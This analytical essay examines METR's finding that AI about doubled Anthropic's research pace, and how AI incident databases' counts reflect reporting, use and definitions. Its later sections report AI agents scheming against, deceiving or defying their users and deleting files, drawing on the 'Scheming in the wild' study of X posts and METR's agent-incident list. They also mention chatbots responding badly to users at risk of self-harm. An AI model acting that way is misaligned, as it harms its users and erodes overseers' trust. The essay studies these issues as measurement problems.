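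The 1.4 is harder to explain. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. If the earlier scores were too low, they account for part of the 1.9. If the other companies' models are more tuned to benchmarks, they distort the comparison, and the 1.9 may be about right for Anthropic. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 describes the uncertainty within one analysis, so it doesn't cover the uncertainty about which explanation is right.

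The unusually slow earlier growth and the reliance on easily checked tasks could both make the real speed-up smaller than 1.9. METR adds that it could also be larger if automating more research tasks is already speeding up progress further. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that members of the team disagreed, though most settled on a doubling.

### How steady growth in compute rules it out

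METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This doesn't mean that compute contributes little to progress. Suppose the AECI rises each year by

r = αg + m

where g is the growth in training compute, measured in factors of ten per year, α is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds, and m is the contribution of everything else. The change in the rate is then

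Δr = αΔg + Δm

If compute grew no faster than before, Δg is zero and the acceleration has to come from m, however large α is.

Some invented numbers show why this argument is fairly strong. If compute grows fourfold a year (g = 0.6), with α = 15 and m = 6, the index rises by 15 points a year. A rise 1.9 times as fast would be 28.5 points a year. For compute alone to cause that, g would have to be (28.5 − 6)/15 = 1.5, which means compute growing 32-fold a year instead of fourfold. Someone with the company's training records would be very unlikely to miss a change of that size.

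The argument has a gap, because α can change too. A company might spend the same total but move compute from general training on text to reinforcement learning, where it may add more points. *METR Time Horizons* explained the earlier acceleration of 2024 this way, and predicted that progress would slow again once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. METR could check this because it had compute figures for each domain, but the public can't.

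Training compute also excludes the compute that researchers use for experiments. If Anthropic gave its researchers much more experiment compute, they could have found better methods faster without any extra help from AI.

### What the 80% means

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls the figure very uncertain. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, summarises part of the reasoning, which is that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. This argument is convincing for a single breakthrough, which would produce a jump and then a return to the old rate, but less so for hiring, because new researchers keep contributing after they join. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025.

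The 80% is a share of the increase, not of all progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI contributes 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and the pace without the additional AI help would be 1.2. The additional help therefore makes the present pace 2/1.2 = 1.67 times what it would otherwise be. For that multiple to reach 2, with AI still responsible for 80% of the increase, the overall pace would have to be about 2.7 times the old one.

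Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Rodriguez describes as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Zvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. On the calculation above, that conclusion depends on whether the factor of 2 refers to the whole speed-up or only to the part due to AI.

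The estimate of AI's effect also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's staff were already using AI between March 2024 and October 2025, so a comparison with that period leaves out whatever help they were getting then. If AI made research 10% faster during that period, its total speedup by October 2026 would be 1.67 × 1.1, or about 1.8 times.

Any such split also needs a convention, such as the Shapley value, for dividing the effects of interactions between causes. For example, AI assistants and spare compute are each more useful when the other is available, because the assistants write experiments that the compute can run.

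### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could not publish key intermediate measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

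Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave the 80% as an expert opinion with little published evidence behind it. In METR's favour, Zvi notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it doesn't seem to have been looking for one.

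The 1.9 is on firmer ground than the 80%, because it comes from scores on an index whose method is public.

McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell by how much. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks. In a 30 November essay about pacing AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). That claim is about full automation, and a company's research can double in speed long before AI can do all of it.

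### Anthropic's earlier arguments

Anthropic had considered the same question in April, when Mythos Preview's scores rose above the old trend. In a passage that andsoitis posted on a forum, Anthropic said it interviewed the researchers involved and traced the gains to "specific human research advances" made without meaningful help from the models then available. Interviews like these can establish who had an idea, but they are much less useful for estimating how many weeks AI saved in coding, debugging and running the experiments that made the idea work, because nobody saw the same project proceed without AI.

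A second argument began from staff productivity and assumed an elasticity, a number that converts extra research output into extra progress:

speed-up in progress = (speed-up in researcher output)^ε

An ε of 1 means that doubling output doubles the pace of progress. The true value is probably lower, because researchers who write code faster still have to wait for compute to run their experiments. But nobody has measured ε well, and the conclusion depends heavily on it:

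| Speed-up in researcher output | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 12-fold | 1.9 | 3.5 | 6.4 |

A threefold gain in output is enough to double progress if ε is high, but even a twelvefold gain is not enough if ε is low.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, its question framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automates research.

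In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

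No measurement in this field can distinguish 1.97 from 2. An estimate of "about 2, perhaps 1.3, perhaps 3" would have given readers a better idea of the evidence than a statement that the figure was above or below a threshold.

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, took the same approach. Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. METR (2026) had tested the model on five tasks over ten business days, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Six weeks later, METR concluded that the pace had doubled. The two statements left readers with very different impressions, but both can be right, since METR's central figures imply an AI-attributable multiple of about 1.7, and the newest unreleased model was still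 in training or had only just finished when the card came out.

### Why people's own estimates are weak evidence

By October, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The figures come largely from informal polls on Slack. Infobae reports that METR treated them as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a company.

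METR also says that the interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. This adds little, because the right choice of ε can make a survey result consistent with almost any pace. A twelvefold gain in output gives a doubling if ε is 0.28, and if the true gain is fourfold, an ε of 0.5 gives the same doubling.

The best-known reason to distrust such reports is a randomised trial that METR published in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

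If tasks had taken 20% less time, as the developers estimated, they would have been working 1.25 times as fast. Tasks took 19% longer, so they worked 0.84 times as fast. Their estimate of their speed was therefore too high by a factor of about 1.5, and they were wrong about the direction. The trial is good evidence that people can misjudge how AI affects their own work, but it is a poor guide to how much AI helps now, because it used tools from early 2025 on projects where the developers already had expert knowledge.

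METR later reported more data in its *February 2026 progress report*. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though neither result was clearly distinguishable from zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. The tasks on which AI helps most were therefore the most likely to be missing from the data. As the tools improve, fewer people will accept being assigned to work without them, so trials like this will become harder to run as the effect grows.

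Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. METR (2026) asked technical workers about both speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The gap makes sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. Someone who makes 20 charts in the time two used to take is working ten times as fast, but the last 18 may be worth very little.

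The respondents also estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, about when AI was slowing down the developers in the randomised trial. These findings don't contradict each other, because the two groups did different work. But memories of an effect that nobody measured at the time are a poor basis for a trend.

The choice of respondents can also raise the figures. wunan quotes an earlier Anthropic system card in which the median reported gain was twofold and the mean more than threefold. Those reports came from power users, whom AI probably helps most.

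### From lines of code to research output

The amount of code people produce is easier to measure than their productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that this implies coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of a researcher at Anthropic. He presented this as his own opinion and said that others at METR disagree.

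The argument assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one and that researchers divide their time sensibly. A standard economic model shows how the reasoning can work:

output = (code)^a × (other work)^(1 − a)

In this model, a researcher who maximizes output spends a fixed share a of their time on coding, however fast coding becomes. If code output rises eightfold in the same hours, coding must have become eight times as fast, and total output rises by a factor of 8^a. That factor is 2.8 if coding makes up half of the work (a = 0.5), 2 if it makes up a third, and 1.5 if it makes up a fifth.

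In the model, more code can partly make up for less thinking, for example when a researcher tries ten variants of an idea instead of working out which is best. In the discussion of Kwa's note, a commenter considered the opposite case, in which every unit of code needs a fixed amount of other work. If a researcher originally spent half their time on that other work, no coding tool could double their useful code, because the other work would then take all their time. Anthropic's eightfold rise would then have to consist mostly of code that adds little.

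One commenter described something like this on their team, which could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. AI may also write longer code for the same job. If it used twice as many lines, the real increase would be fourfold, and with a = 0.5, output would grow by a factor of 2 instead of 2.8.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about the value of the extra code, which line counts don't measure. Engineers could review a random sample of merged changes from both periods and judge how much each one contributed, without knowing its date.

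Even if Kwa's figure is right, it measures researcher output rather than progress. With ε between 0.3 and 0.5, a 2.8-fold gain in output makes progress 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast. This speedup is compatible with METR's estimate of AI's contribution, but only for that range of ε.

### Dividing progress between compute and better methods

Analysts were trying to divide progress among its causes well before AI began to help with the research. They usually asked how much of the improvement in language models came from more compute and how much from better methods, such as new architectures and training procedures.

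*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) answered it with a regression on more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023. In simplified form, its equation was

loss = E + A / (N e^(ut))^p + B / (D e^(vt))^q

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, and t is the year. E is the loss that no model can avoid. The terms with t treat a newer model as if it were larger and trained on more data than it was, and u and v measure how fast that adjustment grows. The regression finds the parameter values that best fit all the models together.

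In the study, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. By the Shapley method, greater scale accounted for 60–95% of the improvement in performance and better methods for 5–40%. These ranges are wide even though the study covered 200 models.

In a regression like this, "better methods" means everything that improved over time apart from N and D, including cleaner data and training on material that resembles the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models lost nearly all of their lead at equal compute on two tests when all models were given the same practice. Part of the apparent improvement in methods can therefore be preparation for the test.

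Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined that residual experimentally by testing individual innovations on small models. Earlier work implied a total saving of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The innovations the team tested explained less than a tenfold saving, and they estimated from other studies that the untested ones added less than another tenfold, for a combined saving of less than 100-fold.

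Most of the missing gain appears only in larger models. The researchers trained models at several sizes and found that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, improves faster with compute than the LSTM, an older design, so its advantage grows with model size. Allowing for this, they could account for a 6,930-fold saving, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

For example, suppose two designs perform equally well at some starting amount of compute, and that beyond it the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^(−0.04) for the old design and as C^(−0.05) for the new one. With 1,000 times the starting compute, the new design matches an old one that used 5.6 times as much. With a million times the starting compute, it matches an old one that used 32 times as much, and the larger saving comes entirely from the added compute, since the invention is the same.

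The part of a method's compute saving that appears only at large scale needed both the invention and the compute, so assigning it to either one is a convention. For the same reason, a regression that assumes a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale will show steady progress in methods even in years when companies mainly built larger models.

### Why correlated causes make the shares unstable

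Compute and methods have also improved together, and a regression can separate two causes only when they sometimes move apart. Suppose that leading models improve by 15 points a year while their training compute grows fourfold a year, or 0.6 factors of ten. An analyst fits

score = constant + α log₁₀C + γt

where γ is the yearly gain from better methods. These two answers fit the leading models equally well:

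| Points per tenfold increase in compute (α) | Points a year from compute | Points a year from methods (γ) | Share due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 3 | 80% |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 40% |

If compute grew at exactly the same rate every year, no amount of data on leading models could decide between them. In real data the correlation isn't perfect, but it still makes the estimates much less certain. If r is the correlation between log compute and time, the standard error of each estimate grows by a factor of

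1 / √(1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.95 between two possible causes makes the standard errors of their estimated effects 3.2 times as large as with no correlation, and a correlation of 0.99 makes them 7.1 times as large. Making up for the lost precision at 0.95 takes about ten times as many models. With correlations this high, small changes such as dropping a few models or adding a variable can greatly shift how much of the faster trend is assigned to each cause, while the fit hardly changes.

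Models that depart from the main trend are the most informative, especially small, recent ones. If a small model matches a much larger one from three years earlier, its own training compute can't be the reason. But developers often train small models on the answers of large ones, so part of a small model's skill depends on the compute spent on the model that produced those answers. Counting only the small model's training compute would give too much credit to better methods.

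METR had the same difficulty with Anthropic, and far less data. AI use at the company rose over time, but its experience and resources probably grew too. Only a handful of models came after the breakpoint, and METR had no otherwise identical company without AI assistants for comparison.

More models from the same company wouldn't help much unless AI use varied independently of everything else. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on making future models more capable, according to Tech Trenches. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, but it has no comparison group because the wait applies to all such research at once. Two weeks is also too short to measurably affect the next model's scores. Giving the newest model to a random half of the research teams for several months would be more informative. The comparison would probably understate the model's effect,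 though, because the teams share code and results, so those without the model would also benefit from it.

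## What makes a count of AI incidents rise or fall

Nobody can rerun a past year of AI use, so analysts have to count incidents from records made at the time, which are mostly news coverage. The count therefore depends as much on how events get recorded as on how many occur.

### Three records and what they count

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects alleged harms and near-harms involving AI systems. Anyone can submit a news report through a web form, and editors decide whether to accept it and which incident it belongs to. They accept a plausible argument that harm occurred and don't define harm strictly. The copy of the database that Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) downloaded in March 2025 for *From Incidents to Insights* contained 962 incidents with 4,743 reports. Some incidents had a single report and others dozens.

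The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated record called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same story into one event. Language models then label the event an incident if an AI system led to harm, a hazard if it plausibly could have, and unrelated otherwise. The monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days. Later articles are likely to become a separate entry, so a long court case can produce several entries.

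MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) by type, cause and severity of harm. It collects no incidents of its own, so its trends can't confirm the AIID's.

Stanford University's 2025 AI Index reported a total of 233 incidents in the AIID for 2024. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that the count rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October. The OECD's page gives two daily averages for incidents and hazards combined, about 10 in one place and 30 in another, or roughly 3,700 and 11,000 a year. Even the lower figure is about 16 times the AIID's total for 2024.

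Much of that gap comes from what counts as one incident in each record. The OECD's monitor has one entry, *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025*, for a whole year of fake videos and voices, and another, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*, for a study of nearly 700 separate cases. A single car crash would also be one entry.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, put one question to both databases. They looked for cases in which a chatbot encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them:

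| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| AIID entries about an individual case | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| Matching OECD entries (United States only) | 8 | 77 | 10-fold |
| OECD individual cases, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |

Of the other six AIID entries for 2025, three were reports of safety tests and three were general stories, including one about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. When the researchers estimated the number of harmful conversations behind each entry instead of counting entries, the AIID's figure rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the 2025 figure came from two of the general stories.

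Both databases show a threefold rise once the entries describe individual people, but this is weak confirmation because the numbers are tiny and both databases draw on the same news.

### A count that doubles while each use gets safer

Suppose that use of a product triples, the rate of incidents per use halves, and detection and reporting together rise by half. Multiplying the three changes gives the growth in the recorded count:

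| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 30 million | × 3 |
| Incidents per million uses | 20 | 10 | × 0.5 |
| Incidents that happened | 200 | 300 | × 1.5 |
| Share detected and reported | 10% | 15% | × 1.5 |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 45 | × 2.25 |

The recorded count grows 2.25-fold, even though each use becomes half as dangerous and total harm grows by only 50%. Two years of 50% annual growth also produce a 2.25-fold increase, so the AIID's rise between 2022 and 2024 is compatible with this history. It is equally compatible with constant use and reporting and a rate of harm per use that more than doubled.

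### Growth in use

Mengesha and colleagues also estimated how many harmful conversations took place, whether or not anyone reported them. They began with the number of Americans using chatbots each week, which they put at about 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI had also published how often its models responded badly in difficult conversations of this kind, from which the researchers estimated 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied these figures to all chatbots:

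| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

On these estimates, total harm rose while each conversation became safer. But the number of users appears in both of the top rows and largely cancels when we divide one by the other, so the fall from 60% to 33% mostly reflects OpenAI's own assessment of its models, averaged over the year. If other companies' chatbots improved less, or if OpenAI's difficult conversations differ from ordinary ones, the real fall was smaller. ChatGPT's share of users also dropped from around 80% to around 60% over the period, so errors in applying its figures to other chatbots matter more in 2025.

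To express their uncertainty, the researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of 2 and each use estimate by a factor of 1.5. In 59% of their simulations, use rose and harm per use fell. In 10%, both rose, and the rest were inconclusive. The researchers drew all four estimates independently, even though the harm estimates were calculated from the use estimates. If OpenAI's percentages are right, which the simulations don't test, this overstates the uncertainty about the change in harm per use.

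Data on use is much better for self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total miles every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, divided the AIID's self-driving incidents by those miles. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the raw count was flat while incidents per million miles fell. The researchers conclude that growing use rather than growing danger explains the number of incidents. That is plausible, but the fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The AIID incidents also seem to include some from outside California and some involving Teslas with human supervision, and the state's total doesn't include the miles driven in either case.

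### Press attention and detection

Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AIID, told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that reporting favours sudden and alarming events. A child gradually becoming dependent on a chatbot rarely produces an event that a newspaper would cover. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

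California's collision reports show how loosely press coverage can track events. Abraham and colleagues compared them with the AIID's incidents month by month and found a correlation of 0.12. Allowing for a two-month delay in coverage raised it only to 0.20, which chance could explain. The AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. Most collisions are presumably too minor to make the news, so the AIID may still be a fair record of the serious ones, but it is a poor guide to how often the cars crash.

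Declining media attention can also lower the count. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests, only as a suspicion, that this growing under-reporting heavily outweighs the effect of greater public interest. The first chatbot to invent a legal case made news around the world, but the five-hundredth may not, so a flat count for that kind of harm could hide a large increase.

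The number of incidents a company finds itself depends on how hard it looks. OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on misuse of their models, and these rise when the companies invest in better detection. A company that doubles its monitoring staff may report more misuse than the year before, even if less took place.

### Who maintains the database, and how

The AIID accepted fewer reports in 2022. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes this to a limitation in data collection, not to a real decline in incidents. The database depends on few people. Most submitters send in one report, but a handful have sent hundreds, and Richards and colleagues found that the top submitters are current or former editors. The count can therefore fall if one of them is busy for a few months.

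The dip also inflates the growth rate Booth reports, because it makes 2022 a low starting point. If the database missed a quarter of the incidents it would normally have recorded that year, growth from 2022 to 2024 would have been 2.25 × 0.75 = 1.7-fold, or about 30% a year instead of 50%. Starting the comparison in 2021 or 2023 would avoid this problem.

In November 2024, the OECD's monitor began using language models instead of an older kind of machine learning to decide what counts as an incident. The OECD has been reclassifying its older entries with the new method. Until it finishes, a jump in the series at the end of 2024 may come from the change of classifier. As with a change of test, running both methods on the same material would isolate the effect of the change.

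### Late additions to past years

People often report incidents long after they happen. According to Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), the AIID keeps adding incidents to past years, so annual totals change after publication. The latest year is less complete than earlier years, which makes recent growth look slower than it was.

Some analysts correct for reporting delays by estimating how many reports have yet to arrive. If 80% of incidents normally enter the database by the following January, a January count of 240 becomes 240 / 0.8 = 300. The 80% is estimated from past years, so the correction fails if editors become faster or slower. That share also varies by type of incident. In the data that Abraham and colleagues used, the average delay for self-driving incidents was 170 days, while half of the deepfake incidents since 2021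 were delayed by a day or less. Applying the same correction to both would inflate the deepfake count.

A simpler approach is to compare counts taken the same length of time after each year ends, such as the count for 2025 as of January 2026 and the count for 2024 as of January 2025. Growth in the database's total is a poor measure of recent incidents. The total rose from 962 incidents in March 2025 to 1,200 in October, but some of the 238 additions were older events.

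### Changed definitions and new duties to report

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares how the main databases define an incident. The OECD's definition requires actual harm or an infringement of rights. The AIID's includes alleged harms and near-harms, and AIAAIC's covers disruptions and crises that become public. A self-driving car that runs a red light and hits nobody could therefore add to the AIID's incident count but not to that of the OECD's monitor, which would treat it only as a hazard.

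The definition of an incident can change the total by an order of magnitude. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. A study of posts on X (formerly Twitter) found 698 incidents of "scheming-related" behaviour in five months. METR's list isn't a sample of the same material, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show how many of the 698 would meet METR's standard. It does show that a database could grow very quickly if it loosened its criteria.

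A new legal duty to report also raises the count, because incidents that companies used to keep private start to appear in the record. How much it rises depends on who must report, what they must report, and whether the public sees it. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply only to a few developers of the most advanced models. According to Mengesha and colleagues, these laws cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and don't require public disclosure. The EU's AI Act covers more companies, but its reports go to different authorities with no mandate to combine or publish them.

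These laws will probably add few entries to the public databases, unless journalists obtain the reports. But a regulator's own count will rise from zero when a reporting duty takes effect, and any growth over the first year or two may reflect companies learning what they have to report.

### Dividing by use

Several adjustments can remove one or more of these influences from a count. In the worked example, where the recorded count grew 2.25-fold, they give very different answers:

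| Adjustment | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | Growth in recorded incidents |
| Divide by growth in use (3) | 0.75 | Growth in recorded incidents per use |
| Divide by growth in detection and reporting (1.5) | 1.5 | Growth in incidents that happened |
| Divide by both | 0.5 | Growth in incidents per use |

In this example, dividing the incident count by use alone correctly shows that the product became safer, but makes the improvement look half as large as it was. If detection and reporting had more than doubled, the same calculation would have wrongly shown the product becoming more dangerous.

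Dividing incidents by use also assumes that the measure of use captures the opportunity for harm. Miles driven are a fairly good measure for crashes, but the number of people with a chatbot account is a poor one for self-harm, since most of them never raise the subject. Opportunity is even harder to measure for deliberate misuse, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues tried to calculate rates for cyberattacks and deepfake scams and concluded that the data were insufficient for both.

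For deepfakes in general, Abraham and colleagues used the number of "stars" that programmers had given to eight free deepfake tools on GitHub, with older stars counting for less. This measures programmers' interest, but it excludes people who use commercial apps and doesn't reflect how many fakes each programmer makes.

### Comparing shares between categories

An analyst who can't measure detection and reporting may be able to cancel them out. If the database picks up the same share q of scams and of privacy breaches, then

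recorded scams / recorded privacy breaches = (q × scams) / (q × privacy breaches) = scams / privacy breaches

and the ratio is correct whatever q is. Suppose that recorded scams go from 40 to 160 and recorded privacy breaches from 60 to 90. Scams have then grown 4 / 1.5 = 2.7 times as much as privacy breaches, however much reporting improved. If better reporting explains the whole rise in privacy breaches, for example, their real number stayed the same and the real number of scams grew 2.7-fold.

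OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, published in 2026, takes this approach. It groups the monitor's news reports into 14 themes and follows each theme's share of the coverage. The themes include synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some shares rose, some rose and fell, and some declined. The paper presents these results as changes in relative visibility, because shares can't show whether the number of reports rose or fell. In the example above, the share of privacy breaches falls from 60% to 36% while their recorded number rises by half.

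In the MIT tracker, the proportion of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the proportion caused by a system's lack of capability or robustness fell. More reliable AI systems would produce this pattern, but so would a large increase in scams with no change in reliability.

The assumption that reporting changes equally for every category is also doubtful. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that the risks newspapers cover vary by country and, in the United States, by political leaning. Right-leaning outlets gave most prominence to malicious use, and left-leaning ones to social, economic and environmental risks. If the mix of outlets in a database changes, each category's share of incidents will change too.

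Shares can still be informative when the differences are large. Booth reports that incidents involving malicious actors rose eightfold between 2022 and 2025. Total incidents had grown 2.25-fold by 2024. Attention alone could explain this gap only if press interest in AI scams and disinformation had grown far faster than interest in other AI harms.

### Scheming reported on X

Another approach is to compare the incident count with a series that responds to public attention but not to the change under study. If both rise equally, attention alone could explain the increase. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, used this method in *Scheming in the wild*, the study that found the 698 incidents. They wanted to know whether AI systems were deceiving or defying their users more often.

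The researchers collected 3.4 million posts from X between October 2025 and March 2026. Each mentioned AI, used words that suggested scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model removed the posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for how strong its evidence was. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored 5 or more and merged those about the same event.

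To allow for growing discussion of the subject, they compared these incidents with two broader groups of posts:

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents with credible evidence | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts with any negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

The number of credible incidents per post about scheming nearly tripled. General chatter about AI therefore can't explain the whole rise.

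The comparison may remove too much, because people would post more about scheming if AI systems schemed more often. Part of the 1.7-fold growth could therefore be caused by the increase in scheming that the researchers wanted to measure.

But the comparison can't detect whether people are posting better evidence. If users learned to attach a clear screenshot to their complaints, more posts would score 5 or higher without any change in what the AI systems did. This is a serious possibility because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest passing mark. The researchers acknowledge that the rise could reflect more reporting of high-quality evidence.

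Use also grew, and neither comparison series measures it. OpenClaw, a popular free framework for running AI agents, came out in November 2025, as did several models designed to work on their own for longer. An agent with access to someone's files has many more chances to delete them than a chatbot does. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they would need the total number of interactions to estimate how prone the models are to scheming, and only the developers have that figure. The study is good evidence that people on X were documenting more of this behaviour, and moderate evidence that more of it was happening. It is very weak evidence on whether a given model had become more likely to scheme on a given task.

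### Estimating unseen incidents from an overlap

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate how many incidents two databases both missed:

estimated total = (incidents in A × incidents in B) / incidents in both

Suppose database A has 200 incidents, B has 150, and 60 are in both. B contains 60 of A's 200 incidents, or 30%. If B also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 150 / 0.3 = 500. Together, the databases contain 290 different incidents, so 210 would be missing from both.

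This assumes that being in A doesn't make an incident more likely to be in B, which is clearly wrong for AI incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) notes that the AIID, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC index similar public reports by different methods. A very widely reported incident will be in all three.

The error can be large. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen, 200 with wide coverage and 800 with little. Each database independently records 60% of the first group and 5% of the second, so each contains 120 + 40 = 160 incidents. The overlap is 200 × 0.6² + 800 × 0.05² = 74 incidents, and the estimated total is 160² / 74 ≈ 346, about a third of the true total. Incidents that never reach any news outlet can't appear in either database, so the method can't count them.

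Poor matching causes the opposite error. If an analyst doesn't notice that two entries describe the same event, the overlap looks too small and the estimate is too large. The OECD's duplicates and general stories make this likely. Measuring the overlap with a source that doesn't depend on the press, such as hospital records or a company's own logs, would be far more useful.

### Rising harm or rising attention

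Under-reporting doesn't by itself support a claim about the trend in AI harm, though arguments that the counts show rising harm usually begin with it. The OECD is probably right that incidents in the media are "only the tip of the iceberg", as is Atherton, who says that all the world's reporting captures a fraction of the harm that people experience. But if the databases caught 5% of incidents in both 2022 and 2025, the recorded growth would be accurate. If the share instead rose from 5% to 10%, half of the final count would be due to better coverage.

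By contrast, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk about the OECD's monitor, reports that incidents are rising in number but have remained a stable share of all AI-related news events. Abraham and colleagues likewise warn that incident reports will lead people to think AI is becoming more hazardous when it is becoming more common.

The stable ratio is good evidence that the share of AI news about harm hasn't risen sharply. It is weaker evidence that harm itself hasn't grown, because AI news also increases when more people use AI. If use, harm and news all tripled, the ratio would stay the same.

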